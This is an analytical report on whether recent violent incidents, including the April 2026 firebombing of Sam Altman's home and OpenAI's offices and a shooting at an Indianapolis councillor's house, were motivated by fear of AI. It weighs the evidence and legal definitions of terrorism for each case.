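These records would not include a protester who dies on hunger strike, however clear the motive. Excluding such a death from a terrorism database makes sense, but it means that terrorism counts cannot measure all the harm that fear of AI may cause.

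### Anti-technology extremism

Some researchers instead classify attackers by their beliefs about technology. Lubrano defines anti-technology extremism as an ideological current whose followers see modern technology as an existential threat and believe violence is justified to resist or dismantle it. They have given up on regulation and want techno-industrial society to collapse.

This current runs through three otherwise hostile groups. Insurrectionary anarchists regard technology as a tool with which elites are building a "prison-society". Eco-extremists believe that they are defending wild nature from civilisation, and some attack people indiscriminately. Eco-fascists believe that technology cuts a supposedly pure white race off from its land. Lubrano finds four elements common to all three:

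- They see technology as a single "megamachine" that has absorbed human beings and cannot be reformed piece by piece.
- They want to preserve what they consider natural and human.
- They expect an imminent apocalypse that will sweep away the existing order.
- They act alone or in small cells, without leaders, to hasten the collapse of civilisation.

Fear of extinction from AI matches the four elements poorly, although Lubrano lists existential danger among the threats that people have historically seen in technology, alongside threats to their livelihoods and sense of identity. PauseAI wants to halt one kind of research until it can be made safe, and Stop AI wants a ban on AGI. Neither demand implies that technology as a whole is the enemy. People who fear superintelligence want to preserve humanity and expect a catastrophe, but they hope to prevent it, and someone who wants civilisation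 to survive AI has no reason to hasten its collapse.

In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), Lubrano includes loss of control and "AI-related existential risks" among the genuine concerns that lawful, non-violent people raise, and he warns against treating campaigners for regulation as extremists. He and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a researcher at the Royal Military College of Canada, said much the same about opponents of data centres at a panel in Washington, according to The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026).

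Yet Lubrano also describes the attack on Altman's home as another step in the escalation of anti-technology violence. He argues that anti-technology extremism is flexible and not limited to the three groups, and that AI has become the leading symbol of the whole technological system. But an attacker who wanted only to stop superintelligence would share the extremists' target without sharing their goal. If attacking an AI company is enough for an act to be called anti-technology extremism, the term describes the target and cannot explain the motive.

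*Beyond Misuse* avoids part of this problem. It extends Lubrano's account but predicts that grievances about AI will spread beyond his three groups, often outside organised movements. It has a separate term, "existential-risk grievance actor", and suggests that the man accused of attacking Altman's home may be one. This term fits anyone whose writings concern only extinction better than the general label does.

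The broad label is still widely used. *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*, an article on the security trade site HSToday, discusses threats to data centres, the Altman attack and the Zizians under the heading of anti-tech extremism. The Zizians are a small group whose associates prosecutors have linked to several killings. Anti-technology violence can also be misclassified as something else. Lubrano notes that researchers have often classified Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombing campaign against technology lasted from 1978 to 1995, as an environmentalist. No comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks exists.

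### Evidence of motive

Intent is what a person meant to do, such as burn down a building, and motive is the reason for doing it. American prosecutors must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt but usually don't have to prove motive, so a conviction may leave motive unsettled. Judges consider motive at sentencing, where facts generally need only be more likely than not. The GTD's researchers work from published reports and need only one high-quality source to record an attack. An entry in the database is therefore much weaker evidence of motive than a judge's finding, and START warns users not to assume that anyone named in it has been convicted.

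Under the GTD codebook, evidence that attackers wanted to influence a wider audience can come from their statements before or after the attack, their past behaviour, or the nature of the target, weapon or attack.

**Written statements** are the most direct of these, especially if the author is known and wrote before the act. In the Altman case, Lubrano quotes a document attributed to the accused, in which the writer planned to "set an example" for others he hoped would kill. If a court accepts that the accused wrote it, it would be strong evidence that he wished to influence others. A short note can prove much less. The one left at the Indianapolis councillor's house, "No data centers", points to a grievance but doesn't show whether the gunman feared extinction, higher power bills or pollution.

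Online history shows what someone believed and for how long, but many people post about extinction from AI for years and harm nobody. Posts are more useful evidence if they change shortly before the attack, for instance from arguments about policy to talk of particular targets. References to Kaczynski need the same caution. Lubrano told the Washington panel that being an anti-tech extremist and ignoring Kaczynski would be "like being a communist without dealing with Marx". But he also said that young people who know little about the crimes routinely share quotations attributed to Kaczynski, so a shared quotation shows little about the person who posted it.

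**The choice of target** can indicate motive when the target is specific. The Indianapolis shooting came five days after a city commission approved rezoning for a data centre that the councillor supported, which makes a local dispute a more likely motive than a general fear of AI. An attack on a researcher who was about to train a far more powerful model would suggest a general fear of AI instead. A data centre is an ambiguous target because anarchists, angry neighbours and people afraid of superintelligence could all have reasons to attack it.

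**Mental illness** may lead a court to find a defendant not responsible for a crime, but whether the person acted for a cause is a separate question. None of the definitions excludes people who are mentally ill, and someone with a severe illness can still act on a political belief. If someone attacked an AI company because of a delusion that its chatbot was persecuting him or her personally, however, the GTD would probably treat the motive as idiosyncratic. *Beyond Misuse* cites a California psychiatrist who assessed two violent felony cases in which a chatbot had reinforced the suspect's delusions before the crime. AI contributed to those cases, but neither suspect necessarily feared it.

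**Mixed motives** are common. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) describes a "salad bar" of sometimes conflicting grievances among violent extremists, according to Global News' *CSIS says violent extremism radicalization becoming more complex to counter*. The service also suspects that some are more interested in how to commit violence than in why. In June 2026 US authorities foiled a planned attack on a martial arts event at the White House, and the Justice Department listed opposition to AI data centres as one motive among several.

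Mixed motives make it harder to establish an AI-risk motive than to meet the legal and research definitions of terrorism. The think tank's definition requires a political aim, which can be a single aim or a mix of several. For an attack to count as motivated by AI risk, fear of advanced AI has to be the main reason for it. Investigators could therefore be certain that an attack was terrorism and still be unable to tell whether it met that test.

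### The fence fire again

In this hypothetical case, a fire at a data centre fence did $5,000 of damage and hurt nobody. Police have no suspect, only an unsigned note saying that AI will cause human extinction.

In the United States, the fire is clearly a crime, but a small outdoor blaze at night may not endanger human life enough to count as domestic terrorism. Prosecutors could argue that it endangered guards and firefighters. The note also weakens their case because it contains a prediction but no demand or threat. If it had read "Ban AI or more sites will burn", the apparent aim of coercing lawmakers would be much clearer. Either way, if police caught the arsonist, the charge would be arson.

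Under British law, $5,000 of damage is hardly "serious", but the arsonist's plan could matter more than the result. If the arsonist hoped the fire would reach the power supply and shut down the servers, it was designed to disrupt an electronic system, even though it failed to do so. Prosecutors would still need evidence that the arsonist wanted to influence the government or intimidate the public, and the note provides little.

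CSIS would exclude the fire because there is no sign that anyone meant to kill. Under Lubrano's account, an anti-technology extremist could have written the note, but it contains nothing about technology as a whole and does not reject regulation, so there is too little in it to classify the writer.

The GTD's rules are the most likely to include the fire, because it was deliberate violence against civilian property and the note suggests a social goal. Researchers would probably code it as a successful attack on a facility, since any damage counts as success. If a neighbour angry about noise had forged the note, the fire might remain in the database, because opposing a data centre can also be a social goal, but it would no longer be evidence of violence motivated by fear of AI.

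Ten such fires in a year could therefore count as ten entries under the GTD's rules and none under the CSIS definition. In practice the GTD would not record any of them, because START lost its funding for data collection and the database ends in 2020.

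## The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's offices

The fire at Sam Altman's gate did little damage. Police have video and a document about human extinction that they believe the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, wrote. Moreno-Gama was a 20-year-old from a suburb of Houston, Texas, who attended a community college and worked at a pizzeria. He has pleaded not guilty to the state charges, and prosecutors have not yet proved any of their allegations at trial.

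### The morning of 10 April

The most detailed official account is *Criminal Complaint* (2026), which Alexis Villalobos, an FBI agent whose work includes domestic terrorism cases, swore to on 13 April to obtain an arrest warrant. A warrant requires only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime, and Villalobos left out facts that were not needed to show it.

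According to this account, Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to San Francisco and at about 3:37 a.m. threw a firebomb at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and he ran away. Surveillance cameras filmed the throw, and nobody reported an injury.

At about 5 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, fuel, a lighter and the document in his possession.

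Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) put the first attack at about 4 a.m. and the second less than an hour later. The times in the affidavit are 83 minutes apart, long enough for a stop in between.

By 14 April officials had not said whether Altman was at home during the attack, according to an Associated Press report published by Newsmax, *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). Moreno-Gama was in police custody when a gunshot was fired near the same house two days after the fire, so he could not have fired it.

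### The charges

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to damage property by fire or explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm. The first charge carries five to 20 years in prison and the second up to 10, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026).

Under US law, the firearm charge covers incendiary bombs, as Villalobos explained. The affidavit mentions no gun among the things police found on the defendant, but the Associated Press described the charge as possession of an unregistered gun.

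The other federal charge applies only to property used in interstate commerce. In Jones v. United States (2000), which also concerned a firebomb thrown at a house, the Supreme Court ruled that the law does not cover an owner-occupied home with no commercial use. Prosecutors may therefore have to rely mainly on what happened at OpenAI's offices, unless they can show that one of the houses was used for business.

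In the larger state case, Brooke Jenkins, the city's district attorney, announced 11 counts, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). Eight relate to the house: two of attempted murder, two of arson or attempted arson, and four of possessing or igniting an incendiary or destructive device. The other three relate to the offices: attempted criminal threats, possession of a flammable substance, and attempted arson of an occupied building. Jenkins said the state charges carry penalties from 19 years to life.

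Three of the 11 counts require intent to kill. Two are for attempted murder and one is for igniting a destructive device with intent to murder. Jenkins alleges that Moreno-Gama meant to kill Altman and anyone else in the house, and that he went there when Altman would be asleep. Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime, at best" and said the only apparent damage was to a gate, according to KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*.

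An attempt to kill someone is attempted murder even if it is feeble, so the size of the fire cannot settle this dispute, which depends on what the person who threw the firebomb expected it to do. The fire reached only an outside gate, which helps the defence a little, because someone determined to kill a sleeping man might be expected to get closer to him. The document helps the prosecution much more, if a court accepts that Moreno-Gama wrote it.

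The second count of attempted murder concerns a security guard at the house. It may be harder to prove, because California law requires intent to kill the particular victim. Villalobos did not mention this guard in the affidavit, and the agent described the document as threatening people who run or finance AI companies.

Prosecutors have been more cautious about calling the attack terrorism than some headlines implied. In the written federal statement, US Attorney Craig Missakian promised to treat it as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that Moreno-Gama acted to change public policy or to coerce officials. The Newsmax report quoted his promise without the condition. The condition matters because an attack meant to punish a company or inspire imitators could fall outside the statutory definition.

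### Plea, custody and later hearings

Moreno-Gama first appeared in state court on 14 April. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported that Judge Kenneth Wine postponed the arraignment for three weeks at the defence's request. Wine also ordered him held without bail. Moreno-Gama first appeared in federal court at the start of May.

On 5 May he pleaded not guilty in the state case. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* reported that the judge also granted a defence request for a mental health evaluation.

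A week later Ward asked the court to release him without bail or set bail at $10,000. She said he had no criminal record, his mother had moved to support him, and churches in Texas and California were ready to help. The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, answered that only luck had prevented a death. Judge Wine refused to release him, Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reported. He found clear and convincing evidence, a standard between probable cause and proof beyond reasonable doubt, that Moreno-Gama was a danger to the public. He cited the violence of the alleged acts and the "lengthy" time spent preparing them. The finding does not determine Moreno-Gama's guilt.

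The next stage was a preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. The court had scheduled it for 15 May, but Moreno-Gama requested an extension, and on 8 July a judge set a new date of 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). News outlets do not appear to have reported what happened that day. Both prosecutions were still open at the July hearing, the last clear public record of the case.

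### The document

The strongest evidence of motive is the document that police found on Moreno-Gama. Villalobos wrote that Moreno-Gama appeared to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas on the day of the attack. If the email came from his account, it would be hard to argue that someone else wrote the text or that he was merely carrying it.

The document has three parts. In the first, which bears Moreno-Gama's name, the writer states that he killed or tried to kill Altman, advocates killing and other crimes against the heads of AI companies and their investors, and lists names and addresses. One reason he gives for acting himself is a need to "lead by example." The second part concerns "our impending extinction" and the danger AI poses to humanity. The third is a letter urging Altman, if he survived, to redeem himself.

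The wording suggests that the writer finished the text before the attack, since he allowed for both success and failure and wrote a letter that only a survivor could read. That makes it better evidence of his motive than an explanation given after an arrest, when a suspect has had time to think of a more flattering reason.

The word "extinction" also places the writer's grievance within the definition of an AI-risk motive. Villalobos reported no complaint in the document about jobs, electricity bills or AI-generated art. However, the agent quoted only the title of the second part and summarised the rest in a sentence. It is not clear from the affidavit how the writer thought AI would cause extinction, or whether he claimed that killing Altman would prevent it. The link between the fear and the attack is inferred from their appearance in the same document. The inference is strong, but a trial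 would probably test it against the whole text.

*Beyond Misuse* hypothesizes that people who fear extinction choose targets whose loss would delay AI. A chief executive could be such a target, but the writer appears to have had a different purpose. The phrase "lead by example" suggests that he mainly wanted others to copy the attack, and the U.S. Attorney's Office stated that he asked people to join his movement. If so, Altman's symbolic value as the best-known person in the industry could have mattered more than any delay to OpenAI's work.

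The document could also fit a wish for recognition, since the writer put a name to it and sent it to people who knew him. A person can want fame and sincerely fear extinction at the same time, and nothing prosecutors have published shows how much each motive contributed.

### The words at OpenAI and the choice of targets

The alleged statement to security staff, that he would burn down the building and kill the people inside, is good evidence of intent but poor evidence of motive. As Villalobos reported it, the statement did not mention AI, extinction or Altman, and an employee with a grudge could have said the same.

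The statement is also second-hand. Guards told investigators what they had heard, and Villalobos paraphrased it. At trial the guards could testify, and the defence could ask whether they remembered correctly. Any recording with sound would be better evidence than their memories.

Someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive and then its headquarters on the same morning, so the house was very unlikely to have been chosen at random. A personal grudge against Altman could explain both attacks, but not a list that included people from other AI companies and their investors. The list suggests hostility towards the AI industry. It doesn't show whether that hostility came from fear of extinction or something else, so the second part of the document is essential for establishing the motive.

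### The posts on PauseAI's forum

Moreno-Gama posted about 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's public forum, which is hosted on the chat platform Discord. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous", Newsmax reported. Discord banned him for "off-platform behavior" after his arrest over the alleged attack.

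These posts show that he was interested in the danger of AI before April 2026. Because he had spent two years on the forum, he is unlikely to have invented the cause to dignify a crime. Ward also said after the plea that her client had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures to address the danger of AI on humanity". The defence and prosecution thus agree that he believed AI was dangerous, but disagree about why he acted and what he meant to do.

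The posts are much weaker evidence about the attack, because they do little to distinguish an attacker from other people worried about AI. The ambiguous message might have hinted at violence or impatiently called for more protest. Readers who know about an arrest are likely to find the violent meaning more obvious than a moderator would have at the time. PauseAI has an interest in distancing itself from the suspect, though investigators can check its count of his messages against Discord's records.

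The posts and the document also differ sharply about violence. If both are genuine, either Moreno-Gama changed his mind or he kept his thoughts about violence off the forum. Private messages and drafts of the document might show which happened and, if he changed his mind, when. Trevisan told the court in May that Moreno-Gama had planned the attack for weeks, which would put the decision in March 2026 or earlier.

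### Mental illness

At the July hearing, the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a mental health diagnosis that qualifies him for diversion, a procedure that lets a California court suspend a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment and later dismiss the charges. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that Moreno-Gama's lawyers were seeking diversion, but Ward told reporters in July that they were not pursuing it for the time being. She said that he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment.

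In April his lawyers said he was autistic and had been in an acute mental health crisis. His parents said he had recently developed mental health problems and they had been trying to get him effective treatment, according to The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home*. In May Ward told the court that he had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. Treatment that began two months before the attack supports her claim much better than a diagnosis made only after his arrest would.

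Prosecutors have not had a full chance to test these claims. In May Trevisan complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. Ward replied that the state had received everything she intended to use and was not entitled to more until 30 days before trial. Judge Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama "may" be seriously mentally ill but did not decide whether he was.

Psychosis would not necessarily rule out an AI-risk motive. Many people who are not ill believe that AI could cause human extinction, and his interest in the subject seems to have begun almost two years before he saw the psychiatrist. Illness might, for instance, have made the danger feel immediate or persuaded him that he had been chosen to act, which would help explain why he allegedly tried to kill when nearly everyone else with the same fear does not.

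If he had a delusion about Altman personally, or heard voices that told him to start a fire, the fear of extinction he expressed might not be his real motive. A psychiatrist who has examined him could help to settle this, but guessing from the published fragments would be unwise. The religious language in the letter to Altman, for example, could be a symptom, or it could simply reflect the faith of a young man who had a church in Texas.

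Trevisan said that the suspect had rented a car, obtained a gun and driven from Texas, and argued that he was "extraordinarily dangerous". This planning makes a sudden outburst unlikely, but it is weak evidence that his reasons were rational, because a person with psychosis can also plan a journey over several weeks.

### The search for a possible helper

In June Maxwell summarised police records that the San Francisco Chronicle had obtained. Police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel on 8 April to request a late checkout for him. The call led them to consider whether he was coordinating with someone else. He had arrived at the hotel on 6 April, spent the night of 8 April in Redding, in northern California, and returned the next day. Authorities have not explained the trip.

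A request for a late checkout is very weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend or relative might make such a call without knowing about any plan. Police had a reason to find the woman, but nothing in Maxwell's account shows that she knew about the attack, and federal and state prosecutors charged only one person in April.

A real accomplice would still change how forecasters and researchers classify the attack. The attack would no longer be the work of one person who had read about AI at home, and the accomplice might have had a different motive. If the two had planned it together, prosecutors could also argue more easily that psychosis did not cause it, though one of them could still have been ill.

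The same records could give the defence a substantial argument against the prosecution's theory. Two days after the fire, a housekeeper found a firearm in a hotel room registered to Moreno-Gama. Trevisan argued in May that Moreno-Gama wanted to kill the people in the house or "to flush them out and kill them when they left". If the firearm was the gun he had brought from Texas, and it was in the hotel room during the attack on the house, he could not have used it to shoot anyone who ran outside. However, he could have left it at the hotel in the 83 minutes between the two attacks, and the document would still be evidence that he hoped the fire would kill.

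### What the courts can settle

A criminal trial decides whether the defendant did what prosecutors allege and had the state of mind that each offence requires. Ward's reported comments have concerned the defendant's mental health and the severity of the charges more than whether he was there, so a state trial would probably focus on intent. Jurors could find that he intended to kill Altman without deciding why. The case could also end in other ways, some of which would give the public less information than a trial.

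| Possible outcome | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for attempted murder | He meant to kill | Whether fear of extinction was the main reason |
| Conviction only for arson or the devices | He committed those offences | Whether he meant to kill, and why he acted |
| Guilty plea | Whatever facts he admits | Anything the plea agreement omits |
| Verdict of insanity | He did it, but was too ill to be legally responsible | Whether he had a political reason as well |
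| Diversion, then dismissal | No finding of guilt | Both intent and motive |
| Acquittal | The prosecution did not prove its case | Who did it, or why, depending on the defence |

Diversion would apply only to the state case. Federal prosecutors could continue, but neither of their charges requires an intent to kill, so a conviction might not settle whether the defendant intended to kill. If prosecutors asked for the terrorism adjustment, a federal judge might examine his motive at sentencing, but only to decide whether he wanted to influence or punish a government. Someone who attacked a company purely to prevent human extinction might not meet that test, even though fear of AI motivated the attack.

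For now, fear of extinction is the best-supported explanation of the attack. Much of the document is about it, it fits the targets, and the suspect's own lawyer says he was worried about the danger of AI. This is a judgement about allegations, and it could change if the full document or the psychiatric evidence supports another explanation.

Even a conviction with a full confession could not show how often fear of AI leads to violence. Suppose that this was the only attack with an AI-risk motive in the three and a half years after PauseAI began in May 2023, and that such attacks happen independently at a constant rate. A standard 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about one attack in 140 years to about three every two years. It is doubtful that the attacks are independent or that their rate is constant. The writer of the document wanted others to copy him, so a second attack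 might be a response to the first, and more people have heard since 2023 that AI may kill everyone.

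## Violent incidents whose motive is unclear or mixed

Four days before the firebombing of Altman's gate, somebody shot at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* lists both attacks as cases in which AI and the technology around it were the target. The attacks probably had different motives, and neither is likely to have inspired the other. The man accused of the firebombing reached his San Francisco hotel on the day of the Indianapolis shooting, so he had almost certainly left Texas before it happened.

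### The shots at a councillor's door

Gibson and his eight-year-old son woke to the sound of breaking glass just before 1 a.m. on Monday 6 April 2026. Neither was hurt. Bullets had gone through the door and landed a few steps from the table where the boy plays, according to Wu in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*. On the doorstep, Gibson found a sealed plastic bag containing a note with the words "NO DATA CENTERS".

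Gibson wrote that 13 shots were fired, in a statement quoted by CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home* reported that he put the number at 15 or more at a council meeting that evening. The difference hardly matters for motive, but the timing of the police response may matter more, because officers said they were called at around 9 a.m., which gave the gunman about eight hours to get away.

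The previous Wednesday, a city commission had approved rezoning a vacant plot in Gibson's district for a $500 million data centre. Gibson spoke in favour and the crowd booed him. When someone asked opponents to stand, most of the room stood. The rezoning still needed approval from the full council, which includes Gibson, so the gunman may have wanted to influence the council's vote.

Residents objected to how the data centre would affect their neighbourhood, Martindale-Brightwood, which is historically Black and has suffered industrial pollution before, including from a lead facility. Local organisers feared that the data centre would set the neighbourhood back again. The developer, Metrobloks, responded with a noise study and a plan for managing the soil, which suggests that people had complained about noise and the soil.

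Someone afraid of superintelligence could also oppose a data centre, but would probably have mentioned AI in the note. That person would also have had more relevant targets than a councillor who voted on a site that no leading AI developer was known to be using.

The number of people with each grievance also matters. Suppose that, among those who might have shot at Gibson's door, 20 were angry about the site for every one who mainly feared extinction, and that the angry ones were five times as likely to write only "No data centers". The odds in favour of a local motive would then be 100 to 1. These figures are invented, but halving both would still give odds of 25 to 1.

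A third possibility is that the gunman had a personal quarrel with Gibson and left the note to mislead the police. The plastic bag suggests that the note was prepared in advance and meant to stay legible, but a forger would have taken the same care. Protect Martindale-Brightwood, one of the groups opposing the project, condemned the shooting and said it had no connection to the note, though it could not speak for everyone who shares its view. Police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident", meaning that they thought the gunman chose this house, but gave no motive.

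The shooting fits the US definition of domestic terrorism quite well, arguably better than the attack on Altman's home does. Firing into an occupied house endangers life, and leaving a note about a pending decision for one of the people who will make it looks like an attempt to influence policy by intimidation.

Police had made no arrests when Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* revisited the case in September, and still had made none by late October. Fingerprints or DNA on the bag, or a match between the bullets and a gun recovered later, could identify the gunman. Establishing the motive would require further evidence, such as messages from before 6 April in which the gunman complained about the site, Gibson or AI in general.

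### The gunshot near Altman's house

Early on Sunday 12 April, two days after the firebombing, guards at Altman's property in San Francisco heard a gunshot and saw a car drive away. According to a police report cited by the San Francisco Standard, the car had stopped nearby at 1:40 a.m. and someone had fired from the passenger window (Fox News, 2026). A camera recorded the number plate.

The plate led detectives to a home in the city, where they arrested the car's 25-year-old owner and a 23-year-old man and seized three guns. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) refers only to "possible shots fired" and a car passing "a residence". It does not mention Altman, OpenAI or a motive.

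Police booked both people for negligent discharge, which in California means firing a gun in a grossly negligent way that could injure or kill someone. They did not list the more serious offence of shooting at an inhabited house. This suggests that detectives lacked good evidence at the time that anyone had aimed at the house, although the eventual charge often differs from an early booking. Fox News wrote that the two had been "charged", but a booking records only the offence police suspect, and the district attorney decides whether to prosecute. News outlets do not appear to have reported any later court proceedings.

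An OpenAI spokesperson also told Fox News the next morning that the incident had nothing to do with Altman and that there was no sign anyone was targeting his home. This carries some weight because the company had little reason to dismiss a real second attack just after its chief executive had been attacked. The Washington Examiner's headline, however, was *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO’s home after last attack*.

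The main evidence for a link is that the shot came soon after the fire and close to the same house. This would be stronger evidence if gunfire in San Francisco were very rare, but people fire guns from cars for reasons unrelated to who lives nearby. Without a bullet in the building, a threat, or a relevant message on either suspect's phone, the incident does not belong in a count of attacks on AI developers.

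### The lockdown at OpenAI

On Friday 21 November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay inside. Police had received an emergency call about a man allegedly making threats and intending to harm people at a building near the offices. The company told employees it had information that someone from Stop AI had expressed interest in physically harming them and had been to its offices before. Later that day, its security team reported no sign of an active threat but advised employees to remove their badges as they left and to avoid clothes with the company's logo.

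The man was Sam Kirchner, the Stop AI founder accused of assaulting a colleague. The group said in a public statement that the assault happened earlier that week, after the colleague refused to give him access to its funds. His talk of abandoning non-violence made the colleague fear that he might get a weapon and use it against people at companies pursuing superintelligence. Stop AI told the police about this fear and expelled him.

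According to the same statement, Kirchner accepted responsibility that day, and his colleagues did not think he had a weapon or the means to get one. On the Friday morning they found his home unlocked and empty, and they alerted security staff at the large AI companies. They said they were worried he might be a danger to himself or others but knew of no specific threat.

According to Stop AI, the alarm began with one person's fear of what Kirchner might do. OpenAI's message described an "interest" in causing harm. Neither account quotes a threat, which a headline about an "alleged threat" can obscure. The emergency call might have contained one, but no recording of it is public. A credible threat to kill would be an extreme act, but a colleague's fear that someone might become violent is not evidence of a crime, even if it is a good reason to lock the doors.

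No attack on OpenAI followed, and no one had publicly reported Kirchner's whereabouts by the end of 2025. If he had attacked an AI company, few people would have doubted that fear of extinction was a motive, because he had founded a group to prevent it. But the only reported violence was the alleged assault, which according to Stop AI was about money. It may therefore not have been motivated by his fear of AI, even though the quarrel took place inside the group.

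### The Zizians

The same distinction matters much more in the case of the Zizians, because people died. Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for a loose circle around a blogger who wrote as Ziz. Many of them met through the rationalist community, a network centred on the San Francisco Bay Area whose members discuss how to reason well and often worry about AI. Yudkowsky's writings did much to create that community. Ziz moved to the area to help reduce the danger from AI, but came to believe that the community's leading organisations had betrayed their principles. In November 2019 police arrested Ziz and three others at a masked protest outside a retreat run by one of those organisations.

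News reports have linked the circle to six deaths, two of them of its own associates.

- **Vallejo, California, November 2022.** Tenants allegedly stabbed their landlord, Curtis Lind, who was trying to evict them over unpaid rent. Lind survived and shot one of them dead. Prosecutors charged two others with attempted murder and with murder over their companion's death.
- **Pennsylvania, December 2022.** Someone shot dead the parents of one of Ziz's associates at their home. Prosecutors had charged nobody with the killings by September 2025.
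- **Vallejo, January 2025.** A man allegedly stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the earlier attack. Prosecutors allege that the purpose was to silence him.
- **Vermont, January 2025.** Three days later David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and a passenger in a car that agents had stopped died in an exchange of gunfire. Federal prosecutors charged the other occupant with Maland's murder and said they would seek the death penalty. The accused pleaded not guilty in September 2025.

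Police in Maryland arrested Ziz and two associates in February 2025. Ziz faced trespass and weapons charges there and a federal charge of being an armed fugitive. As of September 2025, Ziz had not been charged with killing anyone.

None of the alleged reasons for these deaths involves AI. Lind was a landlord and later a witness, Maland was a law-enforcement officer making a stop, and the Pennsylvania couple were the parents of an associate. Nobody attacked an AI developer or damaged a computer, and none of the killings could plausibly have delayed advanced AI.

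The best argument for a connection rests on the group's ideas. Ziz held that a person should never give in to a threat, even when refusing would do them great harm, because people known never to give in have less to fear from threats. Rationalists had developed related theories of decision-making partly to think about how advanced AI systems would behave. Someone who applied this principle literally might fight to the death over an eviction or a traffic stop. If that happened, an idea from debates about AI would have contributed to the violence, but fear of AI would not have been the motive.

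Fear of AI may also have been a remote cause of the killings, since without it some members of the circle might never have moved to California or met. But many other things were causes in this sense, including the Bay Area's high rents. An act counts as motivated by AI risk only if that is the chief reason for it, and the killings are far from meeting this standard, going by prosecutors' descriptions of the charges.

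The group's other commitments were at least as strong. Its members were militant vegans, and Ziz also had an elaborate theory that the two halves of a person's brain can have different values. After his arrest, the man accused of killing Lind wrote an open letter to Yudkowsky and used much of it to urge him to stop eating meat.

The trials could still change this assessment. A jury in the Vermont case might hear why the two people in the car were armed and where they were going, and if the accused were convicted, lawyers would probably argue about motive again when jurors considered the death penalty. The defendants are already well known to have read and worried about AI, so more evidence of that would not be a reason to reconsider, but evidence of a plan against an AI company would be.

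### One grievance among many

The alleged plot against a martial arts event at the White House is hard to classify because the suspects reportedly had many motives. Police began investigating on 10 June 2026, four days before the event, after the mother of a 19-year-old suspect called them. Five people are charged with conspiracy to commit murder, according to the Miami Herald (2026), which described the plot as a sign that anger over AI infrastructure was turning into violence.

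The group's grievances included data centres, but the alleged target was a crowd of spectators and prominent guests on the South Lawn. Someone who mainly wanted to stop a data centre could have chosen a site, a company or a local official. The choice of target therefore suggests that hostility to the government or to the guests mattered more than opposition to data centres. The five may also have had different main grievances, in which case the plot had no single motive.

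The order and frequency of topics in the group's private messages would be better evidence of motive than a list that prosecutors compiled afterwards. If the suspects discussed data centres for months and chose the event only because it was convenient, the Herald's reading would be much stronger. Even then, opposing data centres would not mean they feared extinction unless the messages also showed that fear.

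### Incidents abroad and since October 2026

Most attacks on AI equipment outside the United States have had a clear motive unrelated to fear of AI. On 8 October 2026 a Ukrainian drone strike started a fire at a data centre in Sasovo, Russia, and stopped its operations, according to Reuters and Police1's *Protecting America’s data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*. The site belongs to the Russian technology company Yandex and housed two of its AI supercomputers. Further strikes reportedly hit facilities in two other Russian regions. Sasovo would rank near the top of a list of attacks on AI computing equipment based only on target and damage, but Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an obvious military reason to strike its infrastructure.

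In the United States, the new reports since October concern threats more than attacks. In November, somebody left a note threatening a shooting at a data centre in Fayetteville, Georgia. Managers evacuated part of the site, and police found no danger but named no suspect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Shooting threat forces evacuation at Fayetteville data center*. Police have also not found anyone responsible for bomb threats at building sites in Iowa, Maryland, Utah and Virginia, according to World Journal's *反對數據中心抗議行動升溫 暴力恐嚇與官員死亡威脅頻傳*, which cites a CNN investigation.

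The location of such a note can be more informative than its words. One of the Utah threats was in a portable toilet on the building site, where construction workers are the most likely people to leave a note. A worker might write the same few words to get a day off, because they dislike a supervisor, or because they oppose the project.

### When nobody explains the act

Even when an attack is unsolved, investigators may have evidence such as bullet holes in an occupied house and a council agenda listing what the victim was about to decide. They can often tell from this evidence whether the attacker targeted the victim, and sometimes which decision the attacker wanted to affect, but much less often why the attacker cared about that decision.

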